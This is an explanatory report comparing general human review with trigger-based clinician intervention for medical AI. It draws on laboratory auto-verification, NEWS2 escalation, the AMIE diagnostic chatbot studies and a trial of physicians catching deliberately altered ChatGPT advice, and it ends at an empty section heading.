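# Targeted clinician intervention and general human review of medical AI

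## General review and targeted intervention

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as reading scans, estimating which patients will deteriorate, drafting notes and letters, and answering patients' questions. Because it makes mistakes, most plans for using it make a doctor, nurse or other qualified person responsible for catching them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), two thirds of the health care professionals in an American Medical Association study reported using AI in their work, and many clinicians wanted more oversight of it.

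There is less agreement on how to supervise. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Comprehensive Application of Human Oversight for AI in Clinical Decision Support Tools* describes the stock phrase, "human in the loop", as "widely endorsed but poorly defined". The phrase covers a doctor who reads every sentence before the patient does and, read loosely, a doctor whom the software calls once a week. These arrangements fail in different ways, so they need separate names.

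Under general review, a clinician watches or approves every output of the AI, whether or not anything looks wrong. Replies to patients' messages are a common example. A patient asks whether a new tablet could be causing her headaches, a language model drafts an answer, and a clinician reads, corrects and sends it. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use such draft replies to illustrate AI with a human in the loop.

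Under targeted intervention, a clinician acts only on cases that a stated rule or score selects. Hospital laboratories already work this way. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes a Turkish hospital laboratory that handles about 270,000 tests a month. Software checks whether the analyser's quality control is in order, whether the value has changed more since the patient's last test than normal variation would explain, and whether related results agree. It released the results that passed every rule, 71% of the total, without human review, and sent the rest to a biochemistry specialist. The software follows fixed rules and does not learn, but supervision would work the same way if an AI model replaced it.

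The argument for moving away from general review starts with doubts that clinicians can reliably check AI output. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to check each recommendation. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that the AI marks as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to a needless biopsy, while overriding it requires a written justification and leaves the endocrinologist liable if the software turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues doubt that busy clinicians can be relied on to treat patients and also catch a complex system's errors. AMIA's proposals lean the other way, calling for more human oversight as a tool's potential harm increases. Much of this disagreement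 depends on how many of the AI's errors clinicians catch under each arrangement, which can be measured.

Most real systems combine general review with targeted intervention. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, supervised about 350,000 conversations with its AI coach, which clients use between sessions. For targeted intervention, a second language model reads each message in parallel with the coach. At signs of serious danger, such as active suicidal thoughts, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's own therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Clinicians also read a selection of conversations afterwards, giving priority to safety events and drawing more heavily on low-scoring and very long conversations. They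 add a random sample of unflagged conversations, an element of general review that they need to find out what the trigger misses. Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy, and the paper does not report how many dangerous conversations went unflagged.

### The five parts of an escalation pathway

Escalation means passing a case from software or junior staff to someone with more authority or skill. The handoff is the transfer itself, including the information passed and who becomes responsible. An escalation pathway has five parts: the trigger, the information passed, the person who receives it, the time allowed, and the fallback if nobody responds. Hospitals used such pathways long before AI, and their experience shows where pathways fail.

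The trigger is the rule, score or event that sends a case to a clinician. British hospitals use NEWS2, an early warning score that converts six bedside measurements, including pulse and breathing rate, into points. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response at a total of 5 or 6 and an urgent or emergency response at 7 or more. A single measurement that scores 3 is also a trigger, so that a very abnormal reading is not missed when the other five are normal. With AI, the trigger may be the model's own uncertainty. Deferral means that the AI leaves a decision to a clinician, and abstention means that it withholds its prediction and reports that it has done so.

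The information a clinician receives determines how much work they have to repeat. In Çinpolat's laboratory, the specialist sees which rule stopped the result and knows where to start. Whether the message arrives intact also matters. Laboratories telephone critical results, which point to a threat to life or a need for immediate treatment. *Critical values notification*, a 2015 survey of 69 Nigerian laboratories, found that 38 used the telephone for this, and only nine of those asked the listener to read the result back.

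The person who receives the case must be able to act on it. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a NEWS2 score of 5 or more requires the nurse to inform the patient's medical team immediately and request urgent assessment by clinicians competent in acute illness. At a score of 7, the team must include someone who can manage an airway. For AI, Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. A junior doctor who is not allowed to stop the software does not meet all four conditions.

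Time limits for urgent responses can be hard to meet. Additional NEWS2 guidance from the Royal College of Physicians sets a limit of 30 minutes for an urgent assessment and 60 for a senior review if the patient does not improve. Staff should also record when they escalated and who came. The *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics* set a similar 30-minute target for Croatian laboratories to report critical results. At the South African hospital studied in *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting*, clinicians acknowledged only two-thirds of critical results within 24 hours, and automatic text messages brought no significant improvement over telephone calls.

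The last requirement is a fallback for when no clinician can be reached. Under Australian guidance that MDA National (2019), a medical indemnity organisation, reproduces for its members, a laboratory that cannot reach the requesting doctor, a delegate or a suitable substitute about a life-threatening result should try the patient or carer. Only 18 of the 69 Nigerian laboratories had any arrangement for an unreachable clinician. Software also needs a safe state to wait in, because escalation has no effect if the software carries on when nobody answers. For example, a held laboratory result stays unreleased and a paused coaching conversation stays paused.

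### Measuring a trigger

A trigger can fail through a missed escalation, in which a case that needed a clinician never reaches one, or a needless escalation, in which a clinician receives a case and finds that it did not need one.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the trigger flags, so a trigger that flags 80 of the 100 has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that it does not flag. At a specificity of 95%, it flags 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, here 80 of 575, or 14%. Most flags are false even at 95% specificity because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1.

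Many triggers fire when a score crosses a threshold. A more cautious threshold flags more errors but also more correct outputs. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in a Beijing hospital laboratory, where software released 75.2% of thyroid test specimens and held the rest. Staff reviewed a sample of 381 held specimens and found that the software had held 36 of them only because a value fell outside limits that proved too tight. After the laboratory loosened the limits, the software released 77.8% of specimens, and median turnaround fell from 122 minutes to 89.

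Missed escalations are harder to count because nobody normally reviews the cases that aren't escalated. During a trial run, the same laboratory checked 151 of 4,540 released specimens and found no errors. By the usual statistical standard, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%, or about 90 errors among the 4,540.

### Why reviewers miss errors

When a clinician reviews the AI's output, the catch rate is the share of its errors that the clinician notices and corrects. If the rate were close to 100%, general review would be safe, though slow and expensive, but there are good reasons to expect a lower rate.

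Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should overrule it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) associates it with time pressure and heavy workloads, which AI is supposed to relieve. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammography experiment in which even very experienced radiologists showed this bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of it, following wrong advice and failing to act because no advice came. Failing to act is the greater danger for targeted intervention, because a clinician who has come to rely on a trigger may assume that nothing is wrong when it doesn't fire.

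Another reason is that people are bad at finding rare things. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancers made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference may be due to chance.

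Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, and their radiologists were looking for tumours, not for a computer's mistakes. Still, a doctor reviewing an AI that is right 99 times in 100 is also searching for something rare, and the search gets harder as the AI improves. The effect is also hard to train away. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. In the paper's own experiments, students searching for a letter T among Ls missed fewer targets when the experimenters added extra known targets and gave feedback on them. The benefit went mainly to targets that resembled the added ones. A hospital could plant known AI errors among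 the outputs its doctors review, but this would mostly help them find the kinds of error the hospital had already thought of.

Targeted intervention can also fail through alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive many needless alerts start dismissing alerts by habit, including those that matter. Override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Poor timing contributes to the fatigue. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for one specific purpose and getting a prompt about the patient's resuscitation status, which was not the priority at that moment. However, override rates are a poor measure of fatigue because, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*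 points out, an override may be a justified decision or a sensible reaction to a duplicate message.

### A worked comparison

For the earlier illustrative set of 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, we assume clinicians catch 60% of errors when they review everything and 90% when they review only flagged cases.

| Arrangement | Errors a clinician sees | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| General review | 100 | 60 | 40 |
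| Trigger flags 80 of the 100 | 80 | 72 | 28 |
| Trigger flags 60 of the 100 | 60 | 54 | 46 |

The same clinicians with the same 90% catch rate do better than general review with one trigger and worse with the other. To find the point where the advantage changes hands, write *E* for the number of errors, *g* for the catch rate under general review, *s* for the trigger's sensitivity and *c* for the catch rate on flagged cases. General review leaves *E*(1 − *g*) errors. Targeted intervention leaves the errors that the trigger never flags, *E*(1 − *s*), plus those that it flags and the clinician still passes, *Es*(1 − *c*). These add up to *E*(1 − *sc*). Targeted intervention therefore leaves fewer errors when

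*s* × *c* > *g*.

With the numbers above, the trigger has to flag at least 67 of the 100 errors.

Targeted intervention can leave fewer errors than general review only if *s* and *c* are both larger than *g*, because neither can exceed 1. If the trigger finds 55% of errors and a general reviewer finds 60%, targeted intervention will leave more errors, however good the clinicians are. It also cannot leave fewer errors if clinicians are no better at catching errors in flagged cases than in cases generally, though it may still be worth using because it costs less.

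Clinicians may catch a larger share of errors when they review only flagged cases, partly because they have more time. Reviewing 575 flagged cases instead of 10,000 outputs allows about 17 times as long on each. Errors are also more common among flagged cases, at 14% instead of 1%. In mammography, readers found 70% of cancers when cancers were rare and 88% when they were common. Using those figures as a rough guide, the trigger would need a sensitivity of about 80% to match general review. This estimate favors the trigger, since it assumes that half of all flagged cases are wrong.

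The threshold therefore affects both factors in the product. Lowering it raises *s* but also adds correct outputs to the pile, which may lower *c*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared a tenth of the time and 30% when they appeared once in a hundred. A hospital that keeps lowering its threshold to improve safety may therefore catch fewer errors.

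### What the condition leaves out

The condition counts only the errors left at the end. It ignores the 495 needless escalations, each of which takes a clinician away from another patient, and the errors that reviewers introduce into correct outputs. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracts quality measures from hospital records, in which human error explained nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and human abstractors. If clinicians wrongly change just 1% of the correct outputs they see, general review creates 99 new errors, more than it removes. The trigger with 95% specificity sends them so few correct outputs that they create only about five.

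The number of errors caught also doesn't show how long each correction took. An error that a clinician corrects the next morning counts as caught, although the patient may have needed the correction within the hour.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose 10 of the 100 errors are grave and all 10 are among the 20 that the better trigger misses. Targeted intervention still leaves fewer errors overall, 28 against 40, but it leaves all 10 grave ones, while general review would leave about four. This could easily happen if grave errors tend to be omissions, which give a trigger little to react to. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital cases to AI systems one stage at a time and had each decision rated for potential harm. The failures were mostly omissions of urgent actions and diagnoses settled too early. The study also suggests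 that catching an error does not always make the case safe. When the systems were given the right action and the reason for it, they repaired 73.6% of first errors, but 30.2% of the corrected runs went on to introduce something new and potentially unsafe. When the systems were only told to reconsider, they repaired 24.8% of errors and introduced new risks in 19.7% of runs.

Catch rates can also fall over time. AHRQ warns of deskilling, the decline in a clinician's ability to do a task alone after long reliance on automation, and gives the example of a radiologist who gradually becomes less able to read images without the software. The 90% catch rate in the worked example is for clinicians who trained on ordinary cases. Their successors may have seen mainly the cases that the software sent them, so their catch rate could be lower.

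## AMIE under live watch and under later sign-off

The worked comparison treated general review as a single arrangement, but the timing of the review matters. A clinician can watch the AI while it talks to the patient, or read the results afterwards and decide what the patient should hear. Google has tried both with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research chatbot that runs on the company's Gemini language models. AMIE interviews patients about their symptoms by text and produces a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that might explain them. In a Boston clinic in 2025, a physician watched every conversation live. In a simulation the same year, with actors as patients, AMIE was not allowed to give diagnoses or advice during the conversation, and a physician had to sign off on its conclusions before the patient received them.

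### The clinic study

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report on 100 patients who chatted with AMIE between April and November 2025. All were patients of a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who had booked an urgent care visit, which here means an appointment for a new, non-emergency problem. Up to five days before the visit, each patient answered AMIE's questions from their own computer. AMIE summarised what it had learned, invited corrections, and then offered possible diagnoses to raise at the appointment. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also drafted a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers kept it for later comparison and did not show it to the patient or the clinician.

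Participants had to be adults already registered with the practice, with English as their primary language, a single main complaint, a patient portal account and a laptop or desktop computer. Triage staff had already judged that they did not need emergency care. The study excluded patients with a known pregnancy, because of restrictions from the hospital's ethics board, and patients with mental health complaints, because earlier simulations had not validated AMIE for them.

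Even with this screening, two of the 114 patients who started a session turned out partway through to meet an exclusion, one for pregnancy and one for mental health. In both cases, the complaint in the clinic's records differed from what the patient wanted to talk about, so appointment records alone would not have kept them away from AMIE. Neither is among the 100 patients who completed a conversation.

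Seven board-certified internal medicine physicians shared the supervision. One of them joined each patient on a video call, then switched off their own camera and microphone and followed the chat on the patient's shared screen. Their training told them to interrupt in any of four situations:

- They had an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the AI.
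- They judged that the conversation could lead to clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

The third criterion needs a physician, because it involves foreseeing harm from a conversation that may look ordinary, but almost anyone could apply the last one. Once the chat ended, the supervisor rejoined the call to answer questions and correct any mistakes AMIE had made. After a pilot of ten patients, the team paused recruitment, read every transcript to check that the supervision was working, and left the protocol unchanged.

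No supervisor stopped a conversation, but on three occasions a supervisor spoke to the patient during or at the end of the chat. One asked further questions to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's description of the patient's past operation as upcoming.

These remarks matter more for the choice between general review and targeted intervention than the fact that none of the four stop criteria was met. Software that called a physician only when a criterion was met would have called nobody, and the patients would have gone without all three remarks. None appears to have averted serious harm, but two concerned emergencies, where a missed escalation is most dangerous.

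### What zero stops in 100 can show

Zero is a reassuring number, though 100 conversations are too few to show that dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all such conversations would need a stop. If the conversations are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none in 100 is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

At a true rate of 1%, the chance of a clean run is 37%. At 2% it is 13%, and at 3% about 5%. By convention, statisticians rule out only rates that would give the observed result less than a 5% chance. The highest rate not ruled out therefore solves (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%.

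The rule of three is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer. After *n* trials with no events, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. It also gives the 2% limit for the Beijing laboratory that found no errors in 151 specimens. The clinic would have needed about 3,000 conversations without a stop to rule out a rate above one in 1,000.

The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If AMIE had spoken to all of those patients and 3% of the conversations had needed a stop, there would have been more than 40 stops in eight months. The true rate may well be far lower, but the study cannot distinguish a rate of 3% from zero.

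The 3% limit may also be too low. After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected little loss of quality, but each version alone had only about 50 clean conversations, which allows a rate of nearly 6%. The calculation also assumes that supervisors noticed every conversation they should have stopped. If they noticed 60%, the illustrative catch rate from the worked comparison, the limit for the whole study rises from 3% to about 5%.

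The limit also does not apply to patients unlike these. Brodeur and colleagues point out that participants knew a physician was watching, which probably discouraged them from, for instance, confronting AMIE with claims they had found on the internet. Such claims can make a language model's answers less safe. Because triage staff had already removed the emergencies, no conversation tested whether AMIE would send a real patient to an emergency department, as a chatbot that talks to patients before triage would have to do.

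### Errors that a live watcher cannot see

Eight weeks after the appointments, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the charts of the 98 patients who had attended and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases (90%). It was among the first three entries in 73 cases (75%) and at the top in 55 (56%).

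In ten cases, the list that AMIE showed the patient did not include the final diagnosis, and no supervisor stopped any of those conversations. It would be unfair to count these as failures of supervision, because the right diagnosis often emerged only after an examination, a test or a referral, and a physician watching a text chat has none of these. Live supervision can catch a patient in distress or a plainly dangerous remark, but it is a poor way to catch a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

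The 90% figure may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment, with no diagnostic test to confirm it. The clinicians at the appointments had access to AMIE's list, which may have influenced them and so explain some of the agreement. In the 46 cases that a test confirmed, accuracy was still high, though somewhat lower than in the rest.

Physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's also compared its work with the clinicians'. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the management plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians had the patient's medical record and a physical examination, and they also had AMIE's transcript. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in Google's account of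 the work, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, that the study had no control group and so cannot show whether AMIE improved on the clinic's usual way of working.

The appointment was in effect a second review, by a clinician who could examine the patient, but the handoff to that clinician was less dependable than the live watch. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those 60 they had had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which took time. When a resident (a doctor still in training) saw the patient, the transcript went to the resident and not to the attending physician who oversaw the final plan. When clinicians had read the material, they said in 57% of cases that it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

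### What one physician per conversation costs

Brodeur and colleagues describe live supervision as "resource intensive" but suggest that it can serve as a gold standard. A physician has to be present for the technical set-up, the whole chat and the debrief, and the patient then still sees a different clinician. If each session takes half an hour of the supervisor's time, 100 sessions take 50 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each of the three remarks. Used this way, AMIE adds to the demand for physicians, although a shortage of physicians is one of the main arguments for building it.

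Live supervision also kept some patients out of the study. Participants needed a laptop or desktop for screen-sharing, and about 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of trouble with their devices. Others needed help with microphone permissions and study passwords before they could begin. Just over half of the participants were under 50, whereas more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60. The supervision made the study safer, but it was partly why AMIE was tested on fewer of the older patients who use the clinic most. The supervisors noted that older patients often needed longer conversations because they typed slowly and had longer medical histories and medication lists.

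Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, loosens the arrangement but keeps review of every message. It assigns each conversation to a general practitioner, who has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. The patient no longer needs a physician on the line, but one still has to be on duty at the time. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, argue that the number of clinicians available at that moment will always limit how far such schemes can grow. They propose letting the AI finish the interview alone and having a physician review it later.

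### How guardrailed AMIE works

A live supervisor is needed because the AI might tell the patient something harmful. Vedadi and colleagues try to remove most of that danger by forbidding the AI to give individual medical advice. They define this as a diagnosis for a particular patient or a recommendation suited to their case, such as a drug, a test, a referral or a change of habits. In many countries, only a licensed professional may give such advice. Guardrailed AMIE collects the patient's information, and an overseeing physician gives the advice and remains accountable for it.

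The interview has three phases. AMIE first takes a general history, updating a summary of the patient after each answer. When it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks narrower questions to tell them apart. Finally, it reads its summary back, asks whether anything is missing, takes questions, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

Patients naturally ask what is wrong with them, and a chatbot trained to be helpful may well answer. A separate program, the guardrail agent, checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn to limit the patient's wait. To test the guardrail agent, the researchers had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations. It agreed with the resulting labels 96% of the time. The students agreed with one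 another only 80% of the time, so even people find it hard to separate information from advice. The guardrail agent is a kind of trigger, but it prompts an automatic rewrite and does not call a clinician.

After the interview, AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four sections: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and findings), assessment (the likely diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan (what to do next). It writes the subjective and objective sections first and bases the assessment and plan on them. Then it drafts a plain-language message to the patient.

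The physician reviews all this in a web page called the clinician cockpit, which Vedadi and colleagues designed with help from ten outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or tells the patient that they need a follow-up consultation.

| | Live watch in the clinic | Later sign-off in the simulation |
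|---|---|---|
| What brings in the clinician | Every chat; any of four criteria stops it | The end of every interview |
| What the clinician receives | The chat as it happens | Note, draft message and full transcript |
| Who answers | An internist who will not see the patient at the visit | A primary care physician who takes responsibility for the decision |
| How fast | During the conversation | When the physician gets to the case |
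| If nobody answers | No chat takes place | The patient receives no diagnosis or plan |

### The 60-case simulation

Vedadi and colleagues tested the workflow in a format that medical schools use for exams, in which actors play patients from a script. Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once each with guardrailed AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (American clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). The two human groups, of 20 people each, had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note as AMIE. Twenty more experienced physicians then acted as overseers, without knowing whether a note came from AMIE or a person. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

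| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first in the note | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters favourable about overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE followed the guardrail against giving advice in 54 of its 60 interviews, and the six lapses were mild. Raters judged that none of AMIE's interviews "definitely" contained advice, compared with 15% of the physicians' and 5% of the other clinicians'. In one borderline case, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. However, only one rater judged each interview, and the students' labels had already shown that people easily disagree about what counts as advice.

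AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs in each script, an average of 64%, compared with 40% and 52% in the human groups. The Gemini model that AMIE ran on scored the diagnoses against the scripts' answers, and it scored the plans the same way. AMIE's plans contained only 38.5% of the recommended next steps, slightly more than the human groups' plans, so the overseers had a lot to correct, mostly in the plans.

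The overseers often did not correct AMIE's messages well. They sent 56 of the 60 messages (93%), but the independent raters considered only half of the 60 decisions appropriate. The raters thought that the overseer had not edited the message properly in another 43% of cases, and that there was too little information to decide in the remaining 7%. The high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that AMIE's messages were good enough to send.

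Across all three groups, overseers found a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they reviewed. Their edits tended to improve the diagnoses in the human groups' notes, but for AMIE's cases they raised the rated quality of the diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and lowered it in 13. The worked comparison assumed that reviewers might spoil 1% of correct outputs. AMIE's results suggest that review can do much more damage than that when the AI is already better than the people whose work the reviewer usually checks, although a lower rating is not the same as a wrong diagnosis.

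Vedadi and colleagues offer two milder explanations. AMIE's diagnoses started with high ratings and so had more room to fall. Overseers also said in interviews that they were writing for several readers, including the patient, other clinicians and billing staff, and the raters may have had a different reader in mind. The overseers' edits also improved the follow-up advice and consistently removed AMIE's made-up statements, which were about as common as the human groups' memory errors. On this evidence, sign-off works better as a check on facts and practical arrangements than as a second opinion on the diagnosis.

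Reviewing a case from AMIE took about 60% as long as a full text consultation with a physician did in an earlier AMIE study, so a physician who could hold ten such consultations in a day could review about 17 cases. But the two studies used different physicians and cases, and few doctors normally consult by text, so the time saved compared with an ordinary appointment may be smaller. AMIE's notes also took slightly longer to review than the human groups' notes because they were wordier. The seven overseers interviewed afterwards found the editing mentally demanding.

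The comparison with human clinicians deserves the least weight. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn that the results do not mean AMIE is superior to clinicians, because the workflow suited the AI and nobody had trained the clinicians to use it. Physicians in particular learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and are used to telling patients what they think, so the rule against advice may have disrupted their reasoning. The overseers had no special training either, so practised ones might edit better. The simulation also used actors with 60 prepared scripts, who are no substitute for real patients. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded both AMIE studies and employs everyone who wrote up the simulation.

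### When the patient cannot wait

Later sign-off is weakest on emergencies, where the live supervisors intervened most. Raters checked whether each plan escalated the patient from text to a video or in-person assessment when the case required it. In all three groups, they found few needless escalations but several missed ones. Vedadi and colleagues illustrate the cockpit with a real note from the simulation that does not mention the possible need for hospital admission. This omission falls short of the expected standard of care. Overseers often added an escalation when they edited a note, regardless of who had written it.

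The delay could matter in another of their examples, in which an actor played a 47-year-old woman who had burning stomach pain and had vomited twice in the past week. AMIE questioned her at length, read back its summary and asked whether it had missed anything. She then mentioned for the first time that the vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the upper gut. AMIE said this could be significant and that it had added it to her information. When she asked whether she might have cancer, it declined to discuss specific possibilities and said that a doctor would review the case and that she would receive instructions by email.

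The review then worked as intended. The overseeing physician added safety advice to AMIE's draft, and the final message told her to go to hospital without waiting if the vomiting returned or if she had severe pain or other signs of bleeding. But she would learn this only after a physician had opened the case. Telling her during the chat to go straight to hospital would probably have counted as individual advice and broken the rule. A guardrail against bad advice can also delay good advice that is urgent, and a real patient might be bleeding at home in the meantime.

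The obvious fix is to add a targeted trigger, so that an answer like hers pages a clinician at once while ordinary cases wait their turn. Grow Therapy's software similarly pauses a conversation at signs of danger. The overseers had only two buttons in the cockpit, and they also asked for options to call the patient directly, arrange tests, and summon an ambulance.

### AMIE in 2026

Google has since enabled AMIE to talk with patients over live video. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE by video, AMIE by text and primary care physicians by video across 100 scripted cases with actors. Physician evaluators rated AMIE by video as equal to or better than the physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, planning treatment and guiding physical examinations. This version runs on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while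 guardrailed AMIE ran on the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the 2025 error rates are probably higher than a current system's would be.

The comparison assessed the quality of the consultation, not its supervision, but the system's design affects how it could be supervised. One component speaks to the patient and has to answer quickly. Another works out the medical reasoning in the background, at most once every ten seconds, and can lag behind the conversation. A check on every reply, like the one in guardrailed AMIE, would have to fit into the short pauses of ordinary speech. The video version can also advise a patient during the call to seek urgent care if their breathing gets worse. This avoids the delay in the stomach case, but the patient hears the advice before a physician could sign it off.

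Brodeur and colleagues expect further supervised studies to show which cases an AI could handle with a physician overseeing from a distance instead of being involved in each one. Such targeted intervention needs a rule for when to call in the physician. Their clinic data suggest that the AI's own confidence, though an obvious candidate, would be a poor basis for that rule. AMIE's internal turn-by-turn estimates showed its confidence rising as a conversation went on, whether or not it was heading for the right diagnosis. Its uncertainty did not differ significantly between the 55 conversations that ended with the correct diagnosis ranked first and the rest. Sending only AMIE's least confident cases to a physician would probably have caught its mistakes little better than picking cases at random.

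## Experiments on whether doctors catch an AI's errors

The physicians who rated AMIE's overseers had no answer key, so they had to judge for themselves what a good reviewer would have changed in each note. Two experiments in 2025 avoided this problem by showing doctors AI output with errors the researchers already knew about, so the researchers could count how many the doctors left uncorrected. One used diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, and the other used draft replies to patients.

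### Altered advice from ChatGPT

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The team first reported the trial in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites the journal version, which has "physicians trained in AI literacy" in its title.

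Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their normal reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Another registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specifies that the cases would appear in random order, which made it harder to guess which ones contained errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

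Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They gave credit for the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis, scores were 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

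These averages understate how much a bad recommendation lowers scores, because they mix three flawed cases with three sound ones. If the two groups did equally well on the sound cases, the loss on the flawed cases was twice the average, at 29 points before adjustment and 37 after. The score for the top diagnosis on flawed cases would then be between 54% and 62%, which can serve as a rough estimate of how often doctors caught the AI's errors.

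Even this result may overstate how well the physicians caught errors. About 30% never consulted ChatGPT, so they had no chance to catch its mistakes. If those doctors scored as well as the control group, the ones who did consult it scored only 38% to 49% on the flawed cases. The doctors who never consulted it probably scored somewhat lower than the control group, most of whom had good advice to draw on, so the true figure may be a little higher. The scoring also gave half marks for a reasonable diagnosis that was not the best one, so a doctor who adopted a plausible wrong answer could still earn points.

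### Faulty replies to patients

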